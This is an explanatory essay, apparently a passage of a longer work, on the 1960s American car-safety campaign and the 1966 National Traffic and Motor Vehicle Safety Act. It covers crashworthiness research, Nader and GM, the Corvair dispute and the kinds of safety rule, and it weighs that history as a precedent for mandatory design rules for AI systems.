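# The 1960s automobile safety campaign as a precedent for mandatory AI design rules

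## What is a crashworthy car, and what kinds of rule can require one?

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 gave the United States government the power to set binding safety standards for every new car. Until then, carmakers had decided how much protection a car should offer, and public safety policy had dealt mostly with roads and drivers. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) traces the eighteen months of public criticism of car design that preceded the law, through Senate hearings and a book by the lawyer Ralph Nader. Did exposing dangerous design produce the design rules, and could it do the same for artificial intelligence (AI), where harm is often harder to see, count and trace to a design choice?

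Crashworthiness is how well a vehicle protects its occupants once a crash has begun, as distinct from how well it avoids crashing. Researchers had argued since the 1940s that a car could protect people in a crash, whoever had caused it, and that American cars mostly did not. This was the specific failing that the critics of 1965 had to expose.

### The second collision

Suppose a car from about 1960 hits a concrete wall at 30 miles per hour. The front crumples by two feet and the car stops in roughly a tenth of a second. The driver, who wears no belt, keeps moving at close to 30 miles per hour until his chest hits the steering wheel and the rigid column behind it. This impact between the occupant and the inside of the car, called the second collision, causes most of the injuries.

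Stopping distance determines how violent each collision is. In a steady stop, the deceleration equals the square of the speed divided by twice the distance, or v²/2d. The car, with two feet of crumpling metal in front of it, slows at about 15 times the acceleration of gravity (15 g). If the driver's chest stops within two inches, his chest slows at about 180 g. A steering column that collapses by eight inches under his weight would reduce that to about 45 g. A seat belt reduces it further because it holds him to the car while the front is still crumpling, so he benefits from the car's two feet of stopping distance.

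Real crashes were often worse than this sum, since the impact could drive the column backwards into the cabin. William Haddon, the physician who became the first head of the federal vehicle safety agency, compared the steering shafts of the time to "a spear aimed at the driver's chest" in *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem* (about 1967, published online in 2021). At an engineering symposium in April 1966, he estimated that badly designed steering assemblies had killed at least a quarter of a million American drivers, about half of all drivers who had died in crashes up to then (National Academy of Engineering, *Traffic Safety*, 1967). He called the estimate conservative but did not show how he had reached it. At the same meeting, B. J. Campbell, who ran accident research at Cornell's aeronautical laboratory, complained that the country had no statistics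 good enough to assess the vehicle's role in causing crashes or protecting people during them.

### From survived falls to real crashes

Hugh DeHaven became interested in crash survival after a mid-air collision in 1917, when he was a trainee pilot. He fell 500 feet and survived with two broken legs and a ruptured pancreas. According to Nader, in *Head Knocker/Hugh DeHaven and Collision Safety*, other pilots called it luck, but DeHaven suspected a physical explanation. He began collecting cases of people who had survived falls that should have killed them. One man fell from a 175-foot smokestack onto loose rubble and was back at work after a day in hospital.

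In 1942 DeHaven published his analysis of such falls in the journal *War Medicine*. He concluded that the body can bear about 200 g for brief intervals if the force acts across its long axis, and that structures which soften an impact and spread its pressure could save lives in aircraft and cars. Spreading the pressure matters as much as softening the impact. The driver's 180 g is within DeHaven's limit, but a steering hub concentrates the force on a few square inches of breastbone, while rubble spreads it over the whole body.

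DeHaven studied accidents that had already happened, while John Paul Stapp, an Air Force physician, tested the effects of sudden deceleration on himself. In December 1954 he rode a rocket sled to 632 miles per hour and stopped in 1.4 seconds without permanent injury, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Record-Breaking Rocket Sled Created Modern Safety Standards* (2018). That is an average of about 20 g, and the Stapp Association puts the peak at more than 40 g. He survived because a harness held him in his seat. Stapp had noticed that the Air Force was losing nearly as many men in car accidents as in plane crashes, so he started a second programme, in which dummies rode salvaged cars into barriers and human volunteers tested belts at up to 28 g.

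Researchers needed police records to learn what injured people in ordinary car crashes, because studies of falls and sled tests could not show it. In 1949 Sergeant Elmer Paul of the Indiana State Police had officers record what each victim had struck, and DeHaven, by then at Cornell University, built a larger study on the same plan. Patrolmen and doctors in the sample areas spent sixty days filling in detailed forms on every wreck, according to *Seat Belts*, a history written for the federal regulator (Ronan 1979). Cornell published the first results in December 1954. The researchers found that ejection more than doubled the risk of significant injury and caused the injuries of about a fifth of those hurt, although most motorists believed it was best to be thrown clear in a crash. They recommended stronger door latches and seat belts.

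The Cornell researchers would not say how many lives belts could save, and others' guesses suggest they were right to hold back. One figure in circulation was 5,500 lives, which people credited to Cornell anyway. Ford expected general use of belts to cut annual deaths from 40,000 to 20,000. In a 1955 test, Ford compared 81 crashed cars that had belts with 81 that did not, matched for make, weight, type of accident and speed, and found about 60 percent less injury with belts. The sample was small, but the matching was careful for its day, and the result agreed with the evidence from sleds and falls. By the mid-1950s, people who had studied belts hardly doubted that they reduced injuries, but the size of the reduction was still uncertain.

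Haddon put this work into the terms of public health. He divided a crash into three phases. In the pre-crash phase, alcohol, worn brakes or a badly laid-out road make a collision likely. In the crash phase, the structure of the car and the objects along the road determine who gets hurt and how badly. In the post-crash phase, the speed and skill of the ambulance service determine who survives. Each phase has its own remedies, and the best remedy may not address the cause of the crash. If a drunk driver causes a collision, for example, a collapsible steering column may still be the cheapest way to keep the other driver alive.

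### "The nut behind the wheel"

For decades safety campaigners had concentrated on the first phase, and within it on the driver, whom they called "the nut behind the wheel". The National Safety Council, the leading private safety body, taught that individual carelessness caused accidents and that attention could prevent them. General Motors (GM), the largest carmaker, likewise held that safety meant preventing accidents, which was the job of driving instructors, the police and road builders.

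This was a defensible position. Haddon himself accepted that alcohol played some part in about half of fatal crashes. Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles had also fallen from 8.8 in 1947 to 5.2 in 1961, before the first federal standard for cars, according to Tedlow and Hundt's *Cars and Carnage* (1992). *Four Paradigms* (2015), a history of American traffic safety, treats "Control" and "Crashworthiness" as successive outlooks and warns against judging the people of one period by the ideas of the next.

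But the doctrine had two weaknesses. First, hardly anyone had tested whether the slogans, courses and licence examinations worked. The federal Bureau of Public Roads reviewed the evidence for Congress in February 1959 and found the research on driver training poor and the value of publicity uncertain. It also doubted the familiar claim that drivers caused nine accidents in ten, partly because a wreck often destroys evidence of defects in the car. Second, even if the claim were true, it would not settle how well a car should protect its occupants in a crash.

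Two months later, on April 30, 1959, Daniel Patrick Moynihan brought these points to a general readership in "Epidemic on the Highways", an article in the magazine *The Reporter*. Moynihan, a future senator, had chaired New York State's traffic safety committee. The Federal Highway Administration's *The Federal Role in Highway Safety* (2024) summarises the article at length. Moynihan wrote that telling individuals to drive carefully was like fighting typhoid by urging each family to boil its own water. He also repeated an argument from doctors he had consulted, that nobody could control the country's eighty million drivers, but perhaps a dozen people decided how its cars were built. He quoted a physician, C. Hunter Shelden, who thought that removing the hazards of car interiors would prevent three-quarters of deaths. This was Shelden's opinion rather than a measurement, and the figure was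 probably far too high.

Moynihan also attacked the Council's numbers. The Council had counted 1.4 million traffic injuries in 1957, while the US Public Health Service estimated about 5 million. Different definitions of an injury may explain part of the gap. Still, the two national bodies' figures differed by a factor of more than three, even though car crashes are public, violent and attended by the police.

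Nader, then a young lawyer, published a similar argument in *The Nation* the same month. Muckraker Farm's *The Safe Car You Can't Buy* (1959) contains extracts from it. He thought there would always be bad driving, so the job was "to make accidents safe".

### Ford's 1956 safety package

Ford had already tried to sell this idea with its 1956 models, which went on sale in September 1955. They came with door latches that resisted bursting open, a mirror with a backing to hold its glass, and a steering wheel whose hub sat well below the rim so that the wheel would give way gradually. Lap belts and padding for the instrument panel and sun visors were optional, at $25 for the set. Ford called the package "Lifeguard Design" and set aside a third of its advertising budget to promote it.

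GM's Chevrolet advertised power and outsold Ford. In early 1956 Ford's management moved its advertising back to style and performance, and by late summer the advertisements no longer mentioned safety. The industry concluded that safety did not sell. Moynihan agreed, and he argued for federal action partly because no company would offer protection if buyers punished the one that did.

Ronan disputes the story. One in seven buyers of new Fords ordered belts, far more than the company had expected. Ford's market share rose slightly, from 27.6 percent in 1955 to 28.4 percent in 1956, while industry sales fell by about a quarter. At the Chicago Automobile Show, 31 percent of those who wanted a Ford gave safety as their main reason. These figures make it hard to argue that the campaign hurt Ford, but they don't prove that it helped, since Ford's share rose again in 1957, to 30.4 percent, after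 the company had gone back to selling speed. Ronan also repeats Nader's account that GM executives pressed Ford to drop the theme because talk of crashes was bad for everyone's business. If so, the campaign was cut short after a few months, before it could show whether safety would sell cars.

Either way, hardly any maker competed on crash protection for the next several years, and Moynihan estimated that only about one driver in a hundred used a seat belt in 1959.

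By the mid-1960s, Detroit had adopted some safety devices but had not finished developing others. Better door latches had been standard on American cars since the mid-1950s, and Cornell found that they halved the number of doors that came open in crashes. Belts and padded dashboards were on sale from 1955 and had become standard by the 1966 model year. Researchers understood the principle of the collapsible steering column early, and Haddon dated the first work on such hardware to the mid-1950s, but energy-absorbing columns reached production cars only in the fall of 1966, at three of the four big American makers. A law can therefore spread a device that already exists or push makers to finish developing one that is not ready. Lawyers call a rule technology-forcing when it demands more than existing technology can deliver, so makers have to develop a way to meet it.

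### Five ways to make a product safer by law

A legislature that wants safer products can choose among several kinds of rule, which differ in what they require of the maker. Applying them to AI also requires distinguishing a model from a system. An AI model is a trained network that takes in text, images or other data and produces an answer, a picture or a command. An AI system is a model together with the software, safeguards, interface and people through which it is used. One model can be part of many systems. For example, a model that answers questions about drug doses may be used both in a hospital tool, where a pharmacist checks every reply, and in a public app, where nobody does. The model makes the same errors in both, but they are more dangerous in the app.

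An AI system can also have something like crashworthiness. Suppose the model in a coding assistant mistakenly issues a command to delete a folder. If the software around it keeps a backup, the mistake is no less likely, but the user can restore the folder in a minute. Without a backup, the user may lose a year's work.

The AI examples below are invented for illustration.

| Instrument | What it demands | Car example | AI example |
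|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment standard | The product must have a named part or feature | Every new car must have seat belts | Every public chatbot must have a button that connects the user to a crisis line |
| Performance standard | The product must reach a measurable result in a test, by any means the maker likes | The fuel system may leak only a set amount when an object hits the car from behind at 30 mph | The system must refuse at least 99 of 100 requests for help with a weapon, on questions the developer has not seen |
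| Process requirement | The maker must follow, document or disclose a procedure | The maker must crash each new design into a wall and file the results | The developer must publish a risk assessment before release |
| Recall | The maker must repair or replace products already sold, because of a safety defect | Firestone replaces defective radial tires, at a cost of $135 million | The developer must withdraw a faulty update and supply a corrected one |
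| Liability | The maker must compensate people whom the product has injured, if a court finds it responsible | A widower sues Chrysler over a fuel tank that exploded | A family sues a chatbot's developer over a death |

Only the first two are design rules, which fix what the product must be or do before anyone buys it. An equipment standard is the easier of the two to enforce, because an inspector can see whether a belt is there, but a part can be present and useless. When the magazine publisher Consumers Union tested 39 brands of seat belt in 1956, 26 of them failed, including belts that Chevrolet and Packard offered as options. A law that required only "a belt" would have allowed all 26. An equipment standard could also lock in a part of doubtful value, such as Ford's recessed steering wheel. The wheel looked sensible and many makers adopted it, but by 1966 the Cornell researchers had still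 not found that it significantly reduced injuries.

A performance standard avoids this by specifying the result. The aviation authorities' specification for aircraft belts, which the better car belts of 1955 followed, required the buckle and webbing to hold a load of 3,000 pounds but did not dictate the material. The weak point of such a standard is the test. Roy Haeusler, Chrysler's chief safety engineer, told the 1966 symposium that any pass mark is partly arbitrary, so one car may count as safe and another as unsafe when they are almost identical. He still favoured performance standards, provided the tests matched what happened in real crashes. Haddon worried that rules written in a hurry would lock in the ideas of the time.

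Of the five kinds of rule, process requirements do the least to guarantee a safe product, though they may be useful for gathering information. A carmaker required to crash its prototype and file the results would comply fully by accurately reporting that the crash would have killed the driver. An AI developer required to file a risk assessment could likewise comply by accurately reporting serious risks, so a disclosure law is not by itself a safety standard.

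Recalls happen after cars are sold and cover only defects. American carmakers carried out more than 3,200 of them between 1966 and 1981, and Mashaw and Harfst (1990), in *The Struggle for Auto Safety*, argue that the regulator came to rely on them in place of new standards. But in 1988 a federal appeals court ruled that rear wheels that could lock under braking did not make some General Motors cars defective when the government had no engineering evidence that any part had failed. On Tedlow and Hundt's reading, the regulator cannot recall even the riskiest design so long as its parts do not break. That would rule out a recall over a rigid steering column, which was dangerous because it did not break.

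Liability reaches further, because an injured person can argue in court that the design itself was unreasonable. But it applies only after an injury, and a manufacturer's compliance with a design rule can weaken the claim. In the Chrysler case, a jury awarded $3 million in punitive damages to Jack Wolmer, whose wife had burned to death when another vehicle struck their Plymouth from behind. A Florida court threw out the award in 1986. Other fuel tank designs had been available, but the court reasoned that Chrysler had not shown reckless disregard for life because it had met the federal standard for leakage at 30 miles per hour. Tedlow and Hundt put the speed in the Wolmers' crash at 55 miles per hour.

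## How did public criticism become a federal law in 1966?

At the start of 1965, no general federal safety law covered the design of cars sold to the public. The industry still believed, based on Ford's 1956 campaign, that safety did not sell cars. Asked why carmakers did not offer more of it, Ford vice president Lee Iacocca replied, "Styling sells cars and safety does not", according to Time's *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer*. By September 1966 Congress had ordered the government to write safety standards for every new car, and no member of either house had voted against the bill in a recorded vote.

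### A rising death toll and a shopping list

Traffic deaths fell to 38,091 in 1961 and then rose every year, to 43,564 in 1963, 47,700 in 1964 and more than 49,000 in 1965, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Epilogue* (2024), the closing part of a history of federal highway safety policy. Americans were driving more, but deaths per 100 million miles also rose, from 5.2 in 1961 to about 5.6 in 1964. The earlier fall in this rate had been the best argument for concentrating on drivers, and supporters of that approach could no longer use it. But changes in the cars probably didn't cause the increase, since a 1964 model probably protected people no worse than a 1961 model.

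Public concern about traffic deaths came before the increase in deaths. Sports Illustrated's *The Safety Enigma* (1962) said that Americans had never said or done so much about traffic accidents, at a time when there were still about 38,000 traffic deaths a year.

Congress had taken one small step by then. Kenneth Roberts, a congressman from Alabama, sponsored a bill requiring the government to buy only cars with certain safety features. The House passed it in 1959 and 1962, but it died in the Senate both times. In 1964 Roberts won over Warren Magnuson, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, in a deal that involved support for Magnuson's bill on medical care for fishermen. President Lyndon Johnson signed the Roberts bill that August, and Roberts lost his seat in November.

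In June 1965, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys the government's cars, published its list of 17 features it wanted on 1967 models, including padded dashboards, impact-absorbing steering assemblies and dual brakes. Most of these were equipment standards, as defined in the last section, but they bound only companies that wanted to sell to the GSA, which bought about 60,000 cars a year.

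Even so, the list affected other buyers, though people disagree about how much. Time reported that the industry had adopted half a dozen of the 17 features. Kenneth Whyte, who has written a critical history of the campaign, writes in Quillette's *Lessons for Big Tech from Ralph Nader's 'Sack of Detroit'* that carmakers responded by adopting, in all their cars, nearly every interior change doctors had asked for. That seems too strong, since the doctors had asked for collapsible steering columns, which were still more than a year away.

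### Ribicoff's hearings

In December 1964 Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut read a newspaper article on accident research in which an unnamed researcher said that Detroit's carmakers could build a crashproof car but couldn't be bothered. Ribicoff said later that this was the first time he had heard of the car as a factor in accidents, although he had been a governor and had chaired the governors' committee on highway safety. The research was clearly not widely known, even though Moynihan's article was by then more than five years old.

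Ribicoff chaired a subcommittee that reviewed how federal agencies were organised. It could call witnesses, but another committee would have to write any law on cars. Ribicoff's aide Jerome Sonosky met Ralph Nader while looking for experts. Moynihan, by now an official at the Labor Department, had hired Nader as a consultant at $50 a day. Nader had been compiling a 234-page report on federal safety policy, which almost nobody read. He also became an unpaid adviser to the subcommittee.

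The hearings opened on March 22, 1965. Ribicoff counted 16 federal agencies involved in traffic safety and warned that deaths could reach 100,000 a year by 1975. By Whyte's account, the first three days went badly. Few senators or reporters came, and officials from the Commerce Department and the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare saw no need for the government to do more, but Moynihan did.

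In July, the chairman of General Motors, Frederic Donner, and its president, James Roche, testified to a full room. Senator Robert Kennedy of New York asked how much the company spent on safety. Donner did not know, but Roche eventually said it had spent $1.25 million on outside safety research the previous year. Kennedy then asked for the company's profit, and after some resistance the executives told him it was $1.7 billion.

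By those figures, GM had spent 0.07 percent of its profit on safety. The comparison was damaging but unfair, as Roche and Donner tried to explain, because it left out nearly all the work in the company's own laboratories. GM later put its total at $193 million a year, or about 11 percent of profit, but this included driver training and a good deal of engineering. Neither number shows how much GM spent on protecting people in a crash. The company could have prepared a better answer, and the Wall Street Journal called its executives "astonishingly ill-prepared".

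Nader spent the session behind a door in the hearing room, passing notes to Ribicoff's aide. He therefore helped cause GM's first public humiliation, four months before his book came out.

### What *Unsafe at Any Speed* argued

Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* appeared on November 30, 1965. The first chapter attacked the Chevrolet Corvair, and the rest dealt with the whole industry. Much of that material repeated what crash researchers had been saying for a decade about steering columns, dashboards and door latches. Nader mostly added an explanation of why nobody had acted on the research.

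Nader's explanation was partly economic. In *The Profit in Highway Slaughter*, an article for *The Progressive*, he argued that carmakers paid hardly any of the cost of crashes and that wrecked cars even increased demand for new ones. By one academic estimate, a buyer paid more than $700 for each year's model change, mostly for styling. Nader thought that a few companies alone should not make decisions that could kill so many people.

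Ralph Nader also blamed what he and Senator Ribicoff called the traffic safety establishment. His best example was the President's Committee for Traffic Safety. Its two senior staff worked in government offices and gave orders to civil servants, but most of their pay came from groups financed by the car and insurance industries. Nader accused the National Safety Council of doing no research and never disagreeing with the carmakers. He also said insurers had information linking particular car features to injuries and kept it from the public.

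The Council and Nader also disagreed about how to measure progress. The Council preferred deaths per mile driven, which by Nader's figures had halved from 11.4 per 100 million miles in 1940 to 5.7 in 1964. Nader preferred deaths per 100,000 people, which had barely fallen, from 26.1 to 24.9. Both rates were correct. Each mile had become safer, but an American was about as likely to die on the road in 1964 as in 1940. The Council's statistician reasonably replied that deaths per mile measured risk against exposure. But neither rate isolates the effect of car design, because both also depend on roads, drivers and hospitals. To judge design, researchers would have needed to compare injuries by make and model in similar crashes, and Nader complained that the Council did not separate its figures by make.

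The Council's president, Howard Pyle, sent Ribicoff a rebuttal in March 1966. The industry had funded about 14 percent of the Council's traffic work in 1965 and provided about 6 percent of its total income. Thirteen of the Council's 201 board members worked for carmakers. These figures weaken the charge that the industry had bought the Council, but they do not explain why Pyle had told Ribicoff a month earlier that he saw no need for further federal legislation on vehicle design.

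Pyle's organisation also made one good criticism of the book, that it said too little about whether people would wear their belts. Many design improvements worked fully only if they did. Nader answered in his testimony of February 10, 1966, that he preferred measures that did not need people's repeated cooperation. A collapsible steering column, for example, helps even a driver who has forgotten his belt.

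In the same testimony he asked the federal government for binding performance standards, a research facility, teams to investigate crashes, a national statistical service and better information for buyers. Only the performance standards were a design rule, and the other four would mostly produce the knowledge that rule-makers lacked.

### General Motors investigates its critic

Shortly before the book came out, GM hired a lawyer, who hired Vincent Gillen's private detective firm. The detectives told Nader's friends and relatives that they were checking his background for a possible employer. They asked why he was not married, and whether he might be anti-Semitic because his parents came from Lebanon.

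Injured people had filed more than 100 suits over the Corvair, so GM had a legitimate reason to ask whether Nader was working for their lawyers. Whyte says the detectives did find a connection, and that Nader shared his research with such lawyers. But the inquiry went much further. In a conversation that Gillen secretly recorded, GM's lawyer said the company wanted something on Nader "to shut him up". The recording emerged when Nader sued, and in 1970 GM paid him $425,000 without admitting wrongdoing, according to Weingroff.

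The day after Nader testified in February, a guard noticed two men following him through a Senate office building. No bill existed yet, but Sonosky told Ribicoff that, in his opinion, "a strong auto safety bill has been passed".

The story reached the newspapers in early March. On March 9 GM admitted to a "routine investigation" connected with the Corvair suits and denied any harassment. Ribicoff called Roche back on March 22, this time before a national television audience. Roche said he had not known of the investigation at the time, took responsibility for it and apologised to Nader and the subcommittee. He also promised to give safety "a priority second to none". Ribicoff remarked that the detectives had charged $6,700 and found nothing against Nader. The book had sold steadily but not spectacularly until then, and now it became a bestseller.

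### From a weak bill to a strong one

Johnson had promised a highway safety law in his State of the Union address in January. He sent his proposals to Congress on March 2, a week before GM's admission. The cautious proposals allowed but did not require the Secretary of Commerce to set standards for cars, and they would not make any new safety features compulsory before the 1970 models, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings*. Ribicoff objected that factories would turn out tens of millions of unregulated cars in the meantime.

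Congress then rewrote the bill to require the Secretary to issue a first set of standards by January 31, 1967, and a revised set a year later. The new version also required manufacturers to tell owners about safety defects. Magnuson's committee held seven more hearings, with 40 witnesses.

The industry's position changed almost as fast, according to Helen Kahn, who covered Washington for the trade paper *Automotive News*. At first the carmakers wanted no bill. Then they wanted one that would let them and the states set standards through the existing Vehicle Equipment Safety Commission and leave the Secretary's power optional. After the headlines about Nader and the detectives, they asked for mandatory standards at the House hearings, but still wanted a large role for the commission.

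Congress also refused to rely on the commission, as the carmakers wanted. The Justice Department had warned that the commission would leave the timing of new devices largely to the industry. The states offered little resistance to federal standards. After a delegation of governors met President Johnson, their spokesman, Clifford Hansen of Wyoming, said it was hard to see how states could set standards for new cars. George Romney of Michigan, the industry's home state, disagreed. Johnson replied that fifty different state standards would produce chaos, an argument that was hard for carmakers selling nationally to dismiss.

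The votes were unanimous, including one on a related tire safety bill. The Senate passed that bill by 79 to 0 on March 29, a week after Roche's apology, according to *89th Congress > Senate > Vote 287* in Voteview's database of roll calls. The Senate voted on the main bill on June 24, with Nader watching from the gallery, according to *This Day In History*, and passed it by 76 to 0 in an afternoon. Weingroff gives the House vote of August 17 as 317 to 0, while other accounts make it 371 to 0. The two houses then settled their differences, mostly in favour of the stronger House version, and the House approved the result by 365 to 0 on August 31.

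Johnson signed the Act on September 9. "Now there is nothing new or radical about all this," he said, according to the LBJ Library's *Remarks at the Signing of the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety* (1966). Federal standards already covered food and every other form of transport. *Automotive News* had just run the headline "Tough safety law strips auto industry of freedom", but John Bugas of Ford, who had spoken for the carmakers at the hearings, called the bill "constructive legislation".

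### Was the Corvair a bad example?

The Corvair was a compact car with its engine at the back. On the 1960 to 1963 models, each rear wheel swung up and down on a short half-axle. Nader argued that in a sharp turn the rear wheels could lose their grip with little warning, causing the car to spin or roll over. GM offered an improved suspension as an option from 1962 and changed the standard design for 1964.

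In September 1970 Nader asked the government to investigate. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency that enforces the 1966 law, reviewed GM's documents. In 1971 it ran its own tests in Texas, comparing a 1963 Corvair with a redesigned 1967 Corvair, a Ford Falcon, a Plymouth Valiant, a Volkswagen and a Renault. The engineers applied set steering and braking inputs and measured how each car moved, so that a driver's skill would not affect the result.

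NHTSA's *Evaluation of the 1960-1963 Corvair Handling and Stability* (1972) concluded that the car had no abnormal tendency to lose control or roll over, and that it handled at least as well as some of its contemporaries. The Corvair stayed controllable up to a sideways acceleration of 0.6 g, slightly more than the early Falcon and Valiant managed. Drivers facing a sudden obstacle rarely attempt more than about 0.3 g. GM had supplied the comparative figures for the other cars and the research on drivers' behaviour.

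The finding warrants caution. NHTSA acknowledged that nobody had validated its tests or shown that they matched real driving. Resler, Wright and Caldwell reviewed the work as an outside panel in *Panel Evaluation of the NHTSA Approach to the 1960-1963 Corvair Handling* (1972), but the agency turned down a request for independent observers at the tests.

The accident records were also mixed. In Utah, after adjustment for drivers' ages, a rollover caused the main damage in 9.1 percent of Corvair accidents, 9.2 percent of accidents in other light American cars, and 21.4 percent of those in Volkswagens and Renaults. A second study, which counted rollovers without an earlier collision, put the Corvair at 14.8 percent and light American cars at 10.9 percent. NHTSA called the Corvair's rate "slightly higher", though it was more than a third higher.

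The most serious objection is that NHTSA tested every car at its maximum recommended weight, equivalent to a full load of passengers and luggage. According to Ate Up With Motor's *Reconsidering the 1972 NHTSA Report on the Corvair*, an article on a car history website, the rear wheels of an early Corvair leaned outward at the top when the car was nearly empty, and in a hard turn the suspension could lift the tail and reduce the tires' grip. A heavy load brought the wheels closer to upright. Jerry Titus, a racing driver and journalist, had discovered this in 1960, when he cured the problem by putting about 170 pounds of sandbags behind the driver's seat. Nader's associate Gary Sellers had asked NHTSA to include full-load tests along with tests at lighter loads, but the agency tested the cars only at full load.

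So the official finding is probably right for a Corvair full of people. It doesn't establish how the car handled with only the driver in it, which is how many people drove it, and Titus's evidence suggests that it could then be dangerous in fast corners. It is still uncertain whether the Corvair killed more people than its rivals did. Nader had presented it as a uniquely bad car, and the evidence does not show that it was.

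This did little damage to the argument for general standards. The Corvair was alleged to cause crashes, while the case for crashworthiness rested on what happened to people in a crash. Without Nader's first chapter, that case still had the Cornell data on ejection and Haddon's steering columns. When NHTSA reported in 1972, six years after the Act, there was still no federal standard for handling, which was the Corvair's alleged fault.

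The Corvair example may have mattered more to the politics. When legislators voted in 1966, there was no official comparison with other cars that anyone could use against Nader. The Corvair lawsuits also led GM to investigate him, and that mistake helped him more than any other the company made. He was lucky that the most disputed part of his case provoked it, and other campaigners can't copy this as a method.

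### Who or what caused the law?

Many people at the time credited Nader with the law and blamed GM for it. Morton Mintz of the *Washington Post* described the bill as a vehicle "with Ralph Nader under the hood". Dan Cordtz, who covered the story for *Fortune*, reported that many of the bill's strong supporters considered GM's conduct the most important factor in creating the climate for a tough law. The carmakers' retreat after the headlines supports that view.

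But the scandal does not explain why there was a bill at all. In January Johnson had announced his intention to propose one, and the *Washington Post* had endorsed minimum standards for car design on February 1. Johnson's party also held its largest House majority since 1936. Some federal law on cars was therefore likely in 1966 even if GM had left Nader alone, though it would probably have been weaker. As late as January 24, Commerce Secretary John Connor told executives in Detroit that the more responsibly they led, the less pressure there would be for government action. The administration does not seem to have been preparing to impose deadlines. Judging by the dates, rising deaths and a willing president put a bill before Congress, and the scandal did much to make its standards compulsory.

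Nader's role is harder to separate from that of the officials, because accounts crediting him or the senators largely describe the same few people working together. The Levin Center gives most of the credit to Ribicoff's investigation, which held 11 hearings and questioned 46 witnesses. But Sonosky called Nader "my prime resource, period", and Moynihan kept him on the Labor Department's payroll while he helped the subcommittee.

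The ideas behind the law went back at least to the 1950s. Harold Katz, a Chicago lawyer, argued in 1956 that carmakers could be liable for unsafe designs, and Nader telephoned him to say how delighted he was. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought the revolt against carmakers had "long been brewing" and traced it back at least to John Keats's 1958 book *The Insolent Chariots*. Without the science, Nader would have had only horror stories, but the science was not enough to produce a law. In the decade after Cornell published its first results in 1954, almost nothing happened in Congress except Roberts's purchasing bill.

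Whyte accepts many of these facts but concludes that Congress set out to punish GM and showed little curiosity about what would make roads safer. Some contemporary accounts support him. Elizabeth Drew wrote in the *Atlantic Monthly* that politicians had discovered that "automobile safety was good politics", and the congressmen whom Cordtz interviewed took little interest in the theory of the second collision. Whyte also objects that Nader testified as an independent expert while helping to run the hearings. This complaint is fair, because a witness should disclose such a role.

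Whyte is less convincing on the consequences. GM's shares fell from $105 to $66 during 1966, and he believes that GM and the other Detroit carmakers never recovered their confidence. But share prices in general fell that year, and there are many other explanations for the decline of American carmakers, including some unpopular models.

His strongest point is that a unanimous vote does not show that anyone had weighed costs against benefits. Cars had improved without a federal law, and deaths per mile had fallen by about 80 percent between the early 1920s and the late 1950s. In 1966 it was possible that compulsory standards would add expense and little else. But the bad motives of some legislators are not evidence for this, because a rigid steering column was dangerous even if a senator voted against it out of dislike for General Motors.

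### Conditions to look for in another industry

A single case cannot show which of its circumstances were necessary. The following circumstances seem to have mattered, and each comes with questions that someone could answer about a different product.

1. Both sides accepted the same count of deaths, and it was rising. Ribicoff attacked the National Safety Council and quoted its death figures anyway. Does anyone publish a regular count of the harm that makers and critics both use, and is it going up?

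2. Researchers had worked out how particular features injured people, about a decade before the campaign began. Is there published evidence, from people outside the campaign, that connects a named feature of the product to a measured injury?

3. Several remedies were already on sale, and others were close. Could a large customer order a safer version now, as the GSA did in 1965?

4. A few officials had time and authority to spend on the subject. Ribicoff could summon the chairman of General Motors, and Moynihan could pay for an expert who did not work for the industry. Has a legislator with similar powers held hearings on the product's design, and who is advising the staff?

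5. There were only a few makers, everybody knew their names, and the largest embarrassed itself twice in public. Can ordinary people name the companies responsible, and has any of them done something that voters would find outrageous whatever they thought of the product? This condition probably affected the strength of the law more than its existence.

6. A bill with the president's support was waiting when the scandal broke. If a scandal broke tomorrow, would legislators have a bill to strengthen, or would they have to start from nothing?

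7. The alternatives to federal standards had few defenders. The industry's preferred commission looked like a way to delay, and most of the governors who spoke up did not want the job. Is there a state government or a voluntary body that legislators would trust to write the rules instead?

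## What did the 1966 law require, and how was a car tested?

The *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* required the Secretary of Commerce to write safety standards, and itself included almost no rules on how to build a car. It defined a safety standard as a minimum standard for the performance of a vehicle or its equipment. Each standard had to be practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety and use objective criteria.

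Congress also defined a safe vehicle as one that protected the public against unreasonable risk of accidents caused by its design, and against unreasonable risk of death or injury "in the event accidents do occur". The second requirement put crashworthiness into federal law. A maker could no longer answer a complaint about a rigid steering column by pointing out that the driver had caused the crash.

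### The legal criteria

A practicable standard is one that makers can meet, but the Secretary could still require devices that were not yet on sale. Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* describes the regulator that Congress created as meant to force makers to develop new technology. The Act left unclear how far the regulator could push them. Anyone a new standard would harm had sixty days to challenge it in a federal court of appeals.

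To be objective, a standard had to give a result that did not depend on an official's opinion. A rule that "the steering column shall not endanger the driver" would not be objective, because two honest engineers could disagree about whether a car complied. A limit in pounds of force, measured on a specified block at a specified speed, would meet the requirement.

The standards were minimums, so a car that met all of them was legal but not necessarily safe. Under the law, compliance did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. States could not keep a standard that differed from the federal one for the same aspect of performance, but any government could set stricter requirements for cars it bought for its own use.

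The Act did not require the Secretary to show that a standard's benefits exceeded its costs. The Secretary had to consider the available safety data, consult state bodies, ask whether a proposal was "reasonable, practicable and appropriate" for the type of vehicle, and judge how much it would contribute to safety. Cost still mattered indirectly, because a ruinously expensive standard would hardly be reasonable. But the lack of a cost-benefit requirement supports part of Whyte's complaint about the unanimous votes, since Congress had not weighed benefits against costs itself and did not order the regulator to do so.

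### Labels, fines and letters to owners

The maker certified that each car met every applicable standard and fixed a permanent label to it stating this. The government did not approve cars before they went on sale. Under this system of self-certification, the maker chose how to check that the label was true, whether by crashing a dozen prototypes or by calculation. But it broke the law if it had reason to know, using due care, that the label was false.

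Self-certification cost the government little, which mattered because Congress authorised at most $11 million for the main programme in its first fiscal year. The regulator could inspect factories, demand records, and buy cars to test.

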